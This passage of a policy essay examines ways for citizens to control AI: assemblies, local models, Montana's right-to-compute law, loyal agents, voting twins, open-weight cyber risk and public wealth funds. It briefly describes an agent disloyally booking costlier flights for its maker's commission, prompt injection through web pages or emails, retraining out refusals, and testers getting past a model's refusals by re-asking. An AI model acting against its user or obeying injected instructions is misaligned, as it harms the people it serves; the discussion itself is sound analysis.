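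Organisers also need to guard against bias in the AI they use. Google DeepMind, which built the Habermas Machine, also develops frontier models. If a developer's AI drafted a statement about that developer for citizens to vote on, a slight bias in the wording could affect the result more than any advertisement. Organisers can reduce this risk by using models from several suppliers, publishing the instructions given to the models and letting members rewrite the text. They cannot undo the influence of years of conversations that members had with their own AI assistants before they arrived. To address that influence, a country would need separate rules on political persuasion by AI, and companies would have to let outsiders test for it.

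### The five questions for collective decisions

| Question | Consultations by developers and by California | Irish assembly and referendum | Ballot initiative | BeTrueCore as designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | No: the organiser chooses the question | Partly: parliament chose the topics | Yes, if campaigners can collect enough signatures | Partly: participants write the proposals, but nobody has to act on them |
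| Equal say | Roughly where organisers use a representative sample; no where people volunteer | Yes, in the referendum | Yes | No: votes count from 1 to 9 |
| Effect | Small so far | Large when parliament called a vote | Potentially large, but slow | None |
| Goodwill | No | Partly: politicians could refuse to call a vote but not ignore its result | Yes, as long as courts enforce the law | No |
| Durability | No | Unproven | Unproven | No |

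Ballot initiatives do best on these questions, though they too are unequal, because wealthy backers have more influence. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, paid for most of the campaign for Proposition 24, and an AI company could easily spend more than he did on a proposition of its own. Only about half of American states allow initiatives. Californians could use one to restrict the software that screens their job applications. The federal government does not allow them, so Americans cannot petition to force a national vote on how the Pentagon uses a frontier model.

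## Giving each person control of their own AI

A public vote on AI takes months to organise and binds the people who lose it. Many people want something more limited, which is control over their own assistant, so that nobody else can read, alter or switch it off. For that, they need either a model they can run themselves or enforceable rights against the company that runs it for them. The law must also let them keep the machine, and the assistant must put their interests first when they conflict with its maker's.

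### A model one person can run

The memory a model needs is roughly the number of its weights, also called parameters, multiplied by the space each one takes up. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and users can round them to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. A byte is 8 bits, so 70 billion parameters at 4 bits need 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 bytes, or 35 gigabytes (GB).

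| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | What can hold it at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | A strong personal machine |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | An expensive personal machine |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with several data-centre chips |

A long conversation takes several more gigabytes. In May 2026 NVIDIA and Microsoft announced a laptop chip that can run a 120-billion-parameter model, according to *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger 2026, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Stanger, a political scientist, describes such a model as approaching frontier capability. That description is generous, at least for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model of that size from August 2025. That model scores 141 on the research group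 Epoch AI's capabilities index (2026). GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scores 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159.

The best open-weight models come closer. Epoch AI estimated in May that they had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January, or 8 points on the index. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half compared with private ones, which developers cannot train for. That would make the lag seven or eight months. But most people can't run these models at home. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest in Epoch AI's table, belongs to a family with about a trillion parameters. For models that fit on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of up to a year, as of August 2025. People can rent a server to run a larger model, but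 the server's owner can cut them off.

A developer with far less compute can still produce a model that is only a short time behind the leader's. Developers who come later need less compute to reach the same level because they can use published methods and train on stronger models' answers. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after it, with about an eleventh of the training compute, although Epoch AI marks its estimate of GPT-5's compute as speculative. The compute gap matters more when people use the models. A home computer might draw 300 watts, while a one-gigawatt data centre draws as much as three million such computers. If an insurer and a claimant have identical models, the insurer can still run 10,000 copies to look for reasons to reject claims, while the claimant has one copy to read her policy.

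*All Watched Over* describes how many people on the left in the 1960s hated the large computers made by companies such as IBM. Some Californian hobbyists combined left-wing or anti-establishment politics with a love of technology, and believed that small, cheap machines could make computing a tool of liberation. Their movement led to the personal computer. AI has been moving away from small, cheap machines, since developers improve models largely by spending more on data centres.

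A person who downloads a model can keep it forever, but it will become outdated, and she depends on somebody choosing to publish the next one. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of one of its leading models, but in September it offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so their developers may have trained them to pass China's tests for refusing political questions. An owner can retrain her copy to remove refusals she notices, but she is less likely to find hidden behaviour because she usually doesn't have the training data.

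### Rights against a supplier

Most people will go on using AI that runs on somebody else's servers. Stanger wants suppliers to make four promises to them. Tiering would open ordinary abilities to everyone but require people to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous ones. Privacy would mean that operators could prove what their machines are running but could not read what users do on them. Federation would divide the system among local organisations that answer to their communities and connect through open protocols. Portability would let people move the context an assistant has built up about them to a competitor.

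Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Stanger cites, shows that it is technically possible to keep the privacy promise in a mass-market product. When an iPhone needs a bigger model than it can run, it encrypts the request so that only particular Apple servers can read it. Each server's chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The phone sends nothing unless that fingerprint appears in a public log, and Apple publishes the logged software for outside researchers to inspect. Apple's staff have no tool for logging in to read requests, and the server deletes each one after answering it. Apple could still write software that spied on people, but it would have to log that software publicly before phones would send it any requests.

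The user still has to trust Apple's hardware. She has privacy but not control, because she has no say over which model answers her or whether Apple keeps the service running.

Privacy also makes tiering harder. If an operator cannot see what its users are doing, it cannot notice one working on a pathogen, so safety depends on whom it lets in. Stanger accepts that a powerful system cannot be open to everyone, anonymous and safe at the same time. She compares the identity check to a driver's licence, which establishes who someone is without requiring their allegiance. But the issuer can also refuse licences, and would hold a list of everyone who uses powerful AI.

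For federation, Stanger borrows the idea of a "Kami" from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green. A Kami is a small AI system that serves one community under a charter that expires. A county historical society's Kami might use a century of deeds and newspapers to answer questions, and cite the box and folder for each answer. It would shut down after three years unless the society's board voted to renew it. A resident who found a mistake could complain to people in her own town. Few historical societies could train a model from scratch, though, so they would presumably adapt one that a large developer had published.

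Stanger thinks portability turns the other promises into rights, because people who cannot leave are subjects rather than citizens. She compares it to taking a phone number to a new carrier, which Americans can do because regulators forced the carriers to allow it. An assistant's knowledge of its user is messier than a phone number. European data protection law lets people obtain, in machine-readable form, the data they have given a company. Regulators extend this to data the company observed, but not to what it inferred. Much of an assistant's value comes from its inferences, such as that a user wants blunt answers about her father's illness. AI may reduce this problem, since a new assistant could read three years of exported chats and make its own inferences.

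Even perfect portability gives people only a customer's power to leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called this power "exit" and distinguished it from "voice", which means staying and trying to change what an organisation does. Leaving is a weak threat if the other suppliers offer the same terms, and people can't leave the model that their tax office uses.

### Montana's right to compute

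Rights against a supplier don't help someone whose government forbids her to run a model. In April 2025 Montana became the first American state to pass a law limiting such bans, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe citizens' rights to property and free expression. American courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict fundamental rights, and governments often fail it.

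The Act's broad definition of computational resources includes hardware, software, cryptography and machine learning. Suppose a Montana county banned residents from running language models at home because a few had used them for fraud. The county could point out that the Act lists fighting fraud as a compelling interest. But a court would ask why the county could not prosecute the fraudsters instead, and would probably strike down the ban.

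The Act binds only state and local government. It yields to federal law, so Congress could still ban running AI models at home in Montana. It places no duty on a company that withdraws a model or locks its chips, and it does not provide anyone with a computer. It is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature, or voters in a referendum, could repeal it. According to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), some legislators in New Hampshire want to put the right in their state's constitution, which would make it harder to remove.

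The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that wants Michigan to copy Montana, says Montana's law requires a built-in shutdown mechanism and lets the government restrict people only for reasons of "public health or safety". Both provisions come from an earlier draft by the Montana Legislature and are missing from the final text. People who use AI to run critical infrastructure now need only a risk management policy, and the government has more grounds for restricting everyone than it did under the draft.

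The right could also be used against citizens, because it may protect companies as well as individuals from the majority. A data centre is also property, and the Act's definition of computational resources includes infrastructure. If a county's residents voted to limit what a large AI company could run there, the company could argue that the limit was not narrowly tailored.

### Whose side an agent is on

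Owning a computer does not guarantee control over the AI that runs on it. Stanger points out that an agent can run on someone's laptop under permissions that its vendor wrote and can revise, in which case the vendor's control takes priority over the owner's.

The law has long required people who act for others, such as estate agents and lawyers, to follow the client's lawful instructions, keep her secrets, tell her about conflicts of interest and take no hidden payment from the other side. A loyal AI agent would meet the same standard. If it books a flight that costs £40 more because the airline pays the agent's maker a commission, it is disloyal. The user would struggle to notice, because she asked the agent to search so that she wouldn't have to.

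Developers have published rules on whom their models should obey. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own instructions first, then those of the business that built the app, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution also generally gives the company and the business more trust than the user, but it bars businesses from turning Claude against users' basic interests. These rankings are defensible, because a bank's chatbot should not give a refund just because a user tells it to. They also mean that a user has the least authority over an assistant she may regard as her own. If she runs a model herself from published weights, that changes who can overrule her.

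| Who might overrule the user | On a supplier's server | On her own machine, with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can change the model or its rules at any time | Only through training it did before she downloaded the model |
| The business behind the app | Can add instructions that she does not see | Only if she installs its software |
| The government | Can order the supplier to act | Has to order her, or seize the machine |
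| A stranger | Can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads | Can do the same |

An AI agent that did whatever its owner wanted would be dangerous to everyone else. It would help her stalk a former partner, for example. An agent therefore needs limits that its owner did not choose and cannot remove. Training an agent to follow the law provides such limits, but anyone who has the model's weights can train them out.

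### Delegates and digital twins

An agent that knows someone's opinions could also take part in politics for her. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed this in 2018 under the name "augmented democracy". Voters now choose between parties that each offer a bundle of policies, because nobody has time to vote on everything. Hidalgo suggested that each citizen could train a software agent, or digital twin, to predict how she would vote on each policy separately. Vitalik Buterin has suggested similar personal voting agents.

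In a doctoral thesis at Toulouse, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested how well such twins predict people's choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. They then gave each model the age, sex, education, location and political leaning of someone in the other half and asked it to predict that person's choices.

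The best model, Llama 2, predicted about 77 per cent of choices correctly, and three others predicted about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The models were usually more accurate than simply assuming that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where that assumption is no help.

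The thesis also tested whether predicted choices could supplement a small sample of real ones. The choices of 5 per cent of the volunteers explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in the proposals' popularity across the whole group. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75 per cent. The method is therefore promising for opinion research, though the test estimated the opinions of the 267 volunteers, not those of Brazilians in general.

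A twin that votes has to meet a higher standard. At 77 per cent accuracy, it would vote against its owner's wishes 23 times in 100. The models in the individual test were not given the person's own choices, so they predicted what someone like her would want. A twin trained on her past choices, or built on a newer model, might do better. Some of the models also often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two options. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the technology is not ready for full deployment.

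All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives, and graduates more accurately than other people. Errors that fall equally on both sides shrink a majority but don't reverse it. If 55 per cent of people favour a policy and every twin is 77 per cent accurate, the twins back it by about 53 to 47. But if twins are right 70 per cent of the time for supporters and 80 per cent for opponents, support among the twins is 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.20, or 47.5 per cent. The policy then fails, even though each citizen has one twin and nobody has tampered with the vote.

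Twins also preserve opinions that people might change. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry asked 447 citizens, chosen to resemble the population, to discuss online how platforms should deal with fraudulent deepfake advertisements. According to Stanger, support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the trade-offs. Twins trained on the participants' earlier views would have voted for a policy that many participants abandoned.

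Strangers could also attack twins. Another chapter of the thesis studies prompt injection, in which someone plants text that changes how a model behaves, and defences for systems that summarise a group's views. A safer use of a twin is to pick out the few proposals its owner would probably care about and set out the arguments, leaving her to vote.

### What the same freedom gives a criminal

If people can run a model independently of its supplier, criminals can run it without the supplier's safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix weaknesses or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the company permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights.

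AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, on short security exercises and simulated attacks against whole networks. It performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again. AISI's simulated networks had no human defenders, so the results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-protected company. The US government's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

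The latest figures support this. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the successor, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. Two weeks later, Epoch reported that the model could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The lag keeps people from running the best model at home, but it also gives defenders time to prepare.

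*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for restricting access to advanced AI, treating it rather like the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. It recommends that governments track high-end AI chips and keep them from smugglers, and that developers guard their models' weights against theft. It also recommends that suppliers check who their customers are before giving them access to dangerous abilities, and that nobody publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. The argument depends on how few people it takes to cause a catastrophe. If ten million people run a model and one in a million of them wants to kill on a large scale, there are ten such users, and a single success by one of them could outweigh the considerable benefits to the rest.

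Buterin starts from the same danger but proposes a different answer, which he called "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The *d* stands for defence, decentralisation or democracy, and *acc* for acceleration. He wants society to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and software mathematically proved free of certain flaws. If a new virus could not spread far, fewer people would need to give up their freedom to stop one person from making it. Restrictions require a body with the power to enforce them, and that body may itself become a danger.

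Cybersecurity offers some evidence for this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions. The safety researcher Henry Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

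The two sides differ mainly over how fast defences can reach the people who need them. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to everyone within days, so sharing a model that finds flaws may help defenders more than attackers. Nobody can distribute a vaccine or refit every school's ventilation that quickly. The case for restriction is therefore much stronger for models that could help make a pathogen than for models that are only good at programming. Buterin himself accepts that defence might come too late. In January 2025 he proposed, as a last resort, that large AI chips should need fresh signatures from three international bodies every week. The world could then cut its available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, but the bodies could not switch off one owner's chips and leave another's running.

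Controls on large chips can slow the training of new models, but they would not stop people running existing ones. Epoch AI's estimate implies that within about a year, home computers will be able to run models with abilities now confined to data centres. To keep a dangerous ability away from everyone, a government would have to prevent the release of models that have it or eventually inspect private computers. *All Watched Over* warns against demanding perfect safety. It recalls that Soviet spies were real in the McCarthy era, but that Americans later regretted what they had done to catch them. The warning is fair, but the harm done by McCarthy-era loyalty boards was easier to repair than the harm from an AI-enabled epidemic would be.

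*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to releasing model weights, and objects that people often treat openness as a goal in itself before anyone has shown how to do it safely. A developer could publish most models, delay some until defenders had prepared, and keep a few closed. Somebody would have to assign each model's tier before release, because a model can't be moved to a stricter tier once its weights are published or leaked. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary testing framework does not yet cover open-source models.

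### The lesser version of GPT-6 Astra

Companies already give some users more access to closed models than others. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just classed as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capability, and OpenAI said it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. In April, Anthropic had offered its most capable model to only about 50 vetted partners. Stanger thinks that decision may have been responsible, but objects to one company making it alone.

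Suppose two hospitals want to use the full model to find weaknesses in their own networks. One belongs to a national chain with a security department and a large contract with OpenAI, and the other is a county hospital with two IT staff. The chain is far more likely to pass the vetting, although the county hospital needs the help more. If open-weight models reach a similar level seven months later, criminals will be able to use them against both hospitals.

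Stanger's comparison with a driver's licence suggests a fairer arrangement. Anyone who passes the driving test gets a licence, regardless of how important they are. A developer or regulator could likewise publish the conditions for each tier, decide on applications within a fixed time, give reasons for refusing, and let an outside body hear appeals. Most people would still get the lesser version, because they have no need to attack computer networks. But a small hospital that was turned down could find out why and appeal.

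### Refusing, leaving and running

The test is whether a person can refuse an AI system, leave it and run one of her own. Individuals have made the most progress on running their own. Someone with a powerful computer can run a useful model that nobody else can change, if she accepts one that is about a year old. Leaving a system is possible but difficult, and no supplier yet has to make all of Stanger's promises.

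Refusing AI is hardest, because other people choose the systems they use on a person. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that this right can cover a credit score if a lender relies heavily on it. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that another law authorises. An organisation can often avoid the right by having an official genuinely review each case, but the model still has a great deal of influence.

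Suppose a woman has a private, loyal and very capable AI assistant, and her country's benefits agency uses another model to choose which claimants to investigate. Her assistant can explain the agency's letter and draft an appeal within minutes, but it can't inspect the agency's model or change the threshold a minister set for opening an investigation. If 100,000 claimants had assistants like hers, they could all appeal at once, but the agency could use AI to answer them all. To change the threshold, they would have to win a court case, persuade the legislature or vote the minister out. They would also depend on courts, the legislature and elections to protect their access to their assistants, since a legislature can repeal a right to compute.

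## Giving citizens shares in AI companies and their profits

Most people will never own a data centre, but they could own shares in a company that does. Income from those shares might replace some of the wages people lose if AI takes over their work, and the shares might also give them a vote on what AI developers do. Companies can sell or give away the right to income without the right to vote, or the reverse, so a "stake" in AI may carry either or both.

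### Income without votes, and votes without income

Anthropic separated the two when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. It sold the public 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, all in Class A, one of five share classes (Anthropic, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
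| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | On limited matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |

The general vote elects the other three directors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and the founders hold a majority of that vote. So someone who bought every Class A share would collect a large part of Anthropic's profits but could not elect any director the founders opposed.

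### OpenAI's wealth fund

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. According to Corsummit, AI companies would supply part of the national fund's starting money. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses, and citizens would receive dividends but would not direct the companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that Altman called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription. In August OpenAI gave grants to 14 outside projects to test and challenge its ideas (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026), but the fund does not exist.

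OpenAI has also reportedly offered the public 5 per cent stakes, but the government held none by December. Senator Bernie Sanders says Trump and AI executives have suggested giving "5% of our profits back into the government", Columbia Gorge News reports. Five per cent of profits and 5 per cent of shares can be very different amounts. Anthropic made a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so a claim on its profits would have paid nothing. Five per cent of its shares was worth about $75 billion on 20 November.

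### Sanders's plan for half of each company

Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as income. Under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, any AI company with yearly sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax in shares instead of cash. This would give the federal government half of each leading company, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A large company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI operations (Quartz, 2026).

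Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill to create a $7 trillion sovereign wealth fund for AI, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Seven commissioners would represent the public, and Fortune (2026) reports that the president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them. Thomson Reuters notes that the fund could make annual payments to Americans and pay for needs such as housing. Sanders says the government could block harmful decisions through its voting shares and "an equal representation on each company's board", according to Fox Business' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*.

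Owning half the shares would not automatically give the fund half the votes. If the fund took half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about 25 per cent of the general vote, which elects only three directors. To give it half the votes, the law would have to override company charters as well as transfer shares. With half the seats on a board, the public's directors could stop a training run that needed the board's approval, but they could not make the company run a safety test that the other directors opposed.

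In mid-June the bill had no number and no cosponsors. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. The Democrats' victories in November should help him, but Trump could veto the bill. Trump has said only that a government stake could be "a partnership with the American public" and that his administration would look into it. The companies would almost certainly sue. They could argue that the government was taking property without compensation, or that the bill imposed a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

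### Anthropic's gift to a fund it owns

On 18 October Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* calculates that the first of these increases would come at $124.50 a share. The price on 20 November was $88.91. The fund might give money to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations", and Anthropic is particularly interested in workers displaced by AI. The fund may not use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

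The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the fund's shares are Class N, so they carry no general vote. Citizens have no right to the income either, because Anthropic decides who benefits. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026), experts say the company has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society.

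The pledge needed shareholders' approval, and accounts of its progress differ. UA.News wrote in November that the fund had received its shares, while AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) still described the 5 per cent as a plan. Faisal reported that the fund had given nothing away. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* says the company has promised more detail on governance. Together, the pledge, the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares and a scheme that matches employees' donations are meant to direct roughly a fifth of the company to public purposes, all chosen by the donors.

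Elon Musk, who runs a competitor, suggested giving the shares "directly to the public". Faisal's figure of 847 million shares is about two and a half per US resident, worth roughly $220. If the public means everyone in the world, each person would get a tenth of a share, worth about $9.

### A share of the computers

Altman also proposed, in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their value in shares each year to a fund for all American adults. On a podcast in May 2024 he wondered whether people might need a "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future model, which they could use, sell or donate, for example to cancer research. He has not published a detailed plan, and nobody has adopted one.

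Compute differs from cash because AI developers need it themselves. If citizens owned most of a country's compute, a developer would have to buy some of it back to train its next model, and people who disliked the project could refuse to sell. This would give citizens bargaining power even if nobody needed their work. But whoever controlled the data centres holding the chips could ignore a refusal unless a court enforced it.

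Each person's share of computing power would also be small for now. Ten gigawatts of data centres, divided equally among Americans, comes to about 29 watts each, roughly a tenth of what a powerful home computer draws. Most people would not use their share all day, so they could save it up or sell it. If they mostly sold it to the developers, universal basic compute would in effect become a small cash payment again.

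### What a stake would pay

The figures below assume that a fund pays out 4 per cent of its value each year, divided equally among 342 million US residents. They also assume that six of the largest AI companies are together worth $16 trillion.

| Stake | Value | Per person | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 value ($852 billion) | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of OpenAI at its latest value ($1.25 trillion) | $62.5 billion | $183 | $7 |
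| 5% of Anthropic at $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $219 | $9 |
| 5% of all six companies | $800 billion | $2,340 | $94 |
| Sanders's fund, by his own estimate | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $819 |
| 50% of all six companies | $8 trillion | $23,400 | $936 |

Alaska pays its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in 2025 each received $1,000. Only the two largest stakes would pay close to that much. A payment of $94 is about three hours' wages for a typical full-time American worker.

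Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay people. If it sold 4 per cent of its holding every year, a fund that started with half of a company's votes would have a third of them after ten years. A law that promised citizens both income and control would therefore have to specify which takes priority when the company pays no dividend.

These payments are small partly because AI has not yet replaced much work. Suppose that half of American wages, about $6.5 trillion a year, became profit for the six companies, and that they paid 21 per cent tax and distributed the rest to shareholders. Lost wages would average $19,000 per resident. A 5 per cent stake would pay each resident about $750 a year, or 4 per cent of that loss, and a 50 per cent stake about $7,500, or 40 per cent. Congress could also spend the extra tax. A stake is thus a kind of insurance,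 since it pays most when people need it most, but a 5 per cent stake would leave most of the loss uncovered.

### How Alaska and Norway run their funds

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals must go into it, and nobody may spend the principal without another amendment. A state corporation invests the money under six trustees appointed by the governor. The legislature decides how to spend the earnings, and since 1982 the state has paid part of them in equal dividends to residents, including children. Governor Jay Hammond, who championed the dividend, hoped it would give every Alaskan a personal reason to stop politicians from raiding the fund.

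Norway's fund is much larger, at about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, but it doesn't pay them individually. The finance ministry sets its rules, the central bank invests it outside Norway, and parliament debates a report on it every year. Governments are supposed to spend no more than its expected long-run return, currently 3 per cent. That money goes into the national budget, so Norwegians benefit from the fund through hospitals, schools and pensions, and they influence it through elections.

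The Norwegian fund votes as a shareholder and publishes its votes before company meetings. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1 trillion. It owned a little over 1 per cent of the company, and more than three-quarters of the votes cast were in favour. A 5 per cent stake in an AI company, even with voting rights, would also be too small to change the result unless the other shareholders were closely divided. Norway also limits the fund to 10 per cent of any listed company's votes, because it wants the fund to be an investor and not a controlling owner. A fund that manages public wealth well may therefore be badly suited to controlling AI.

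### When the government can cancel the payment

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. At first this hardly seemed to matter. When officials asked voters in 1999 whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83 per cent said no. But oil prices collapsed in 2014, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, which fell to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete for money each year like any other state programme, even though a statute set a formula for it.

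Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay the full dividend and pay back what earlier cuts had withheld. The legislature never agreed to the back payments, and it has not followed the old formula since. The fund's earnings have become the largest source of money for ordinary state spending, so a bigger dividend now means less money for schools and police, or new taxes. Some legislators have tried and failed to put the dividend in the constitution.

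Hammond was partly right, since the dividend survives and politicians lose votes by cutting it. But a governor halved it with one veto, even though Alaskans had received it for 34 years and could vote, strike and move away. People would be in a weaker position if they depended on an AI dividend for most of their income and their government didn't need their work.

A constitutional entitlement would be stronger. The constitution could set the formula, order the treasury to pay without a yearly vote, and let any resident sue if it failed to. But legislators could not redirect the money in a war or a recession, and would have to raise taxes or cut other spending. Altman's 2021 essay also suggested a constitutional amendment, but to set the permitted range of the tax, mainly so that people could not keep voting themselves more money. Such a range could protect companies from voters who want a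 higher tax, as well as protecting citizens from a government that wants to cut it.

Another way to protect people is to give them the shares outright, as Musk suggested. The government would then have to pay compensation to take them back. Russia tried something similar in 1992, when it gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers for a few dollars, and a small group of businessmen ended up with the most valuable companies. A government could ban people from selling their shares, but the shares would then be of little use to someone who needed cash for an operation. A workable compromise might let people spend the income freely while the voting rights stay with them for life.

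### Whether ownership gives citizens leverage

An entitlement to income can protect people from poverty, but it gives them little bargaining power. Workers can strike, but refusing a dividend only saves the government money. The argument about gradual disempowerment therefore gives a reason to distrust even generous payments from the state.

Votes in a company are more like leverage, because directors who lose them lose their jobs, and the votes do not depend on anyone's labour. But under Sanders's plan, seven commissioners nominated by the president would cast them. If the president could also dismiss the commissioners, he would effectively control half of every large AI company as well as the army, and the public stake would become another route to state control.

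A law could instead require the commissioners to follow instructions from citizens. For example, before voting on whether to build a much more capable model, they might have to put the question to an assembly chosen by lot and vote as it decided. This would give the assembly power over the company that no developer has offered in a consultation. No proposal described here includes such a rule, though Congress could add one to Sanders's bill without changing how the bill would raise the money.

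### Objections, and what a better fund would look like

The most serious objection is that the state would be regulating companies whose profits it shared. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that public ownership would give the government a reason to remove regulations. Suppose officials are considering delaying a dangerous model, and investors expect the delay to reduce the value of AI companies by 10 per cent. Sanders's $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, about $2,000 per American. His office says the companies would bear any losses, but it is hard to see how they could compensate the fund for a fall in their own share price.

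Norway has already felt this pressure. Its fund excludes some companies on ethical grounds, such as those that contribute to serious human rights abuses. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the exclusion rules might force the fund to sell its biggest technology holdings, and in November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Norway doesn't even regulate those companies at home the way the United States regulates OpenAI.

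One reply is to put non-voting shares in a separate fund that no regulator controls. Officials then couldn't use the shares to command a company, and regulators' budgets wouldn't depend on them. But voters and legislators would still lose money when they regulated AI strictly, and citizens would have given up votes that might have given them some control over the companies. Spreading the money across thousands of businesses, as OpenAI suggests, deals with the financial pressure better. If a rule cost AI developers $100 billion but saved other companies as much, a fund that owned the same share of every company would neither gain nor lose.

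Companies might also offer shares in return for lenient regulation. A developer that volunteers a 5 per cent stake can expect gratitude from the officials who decide whether to test its models, and it can withhold the rest of its offer if they are too strict. Goldman (2026) reports that critics already see OpenAI's policy ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". There would be much less room for such a bargain if Congress taxed every developer at the same rate and promised nothing in return. Citizens would also have more reason to oppose safety laws as their payments grew. Few would do so to protect $94 a year, but many might for $7,500.

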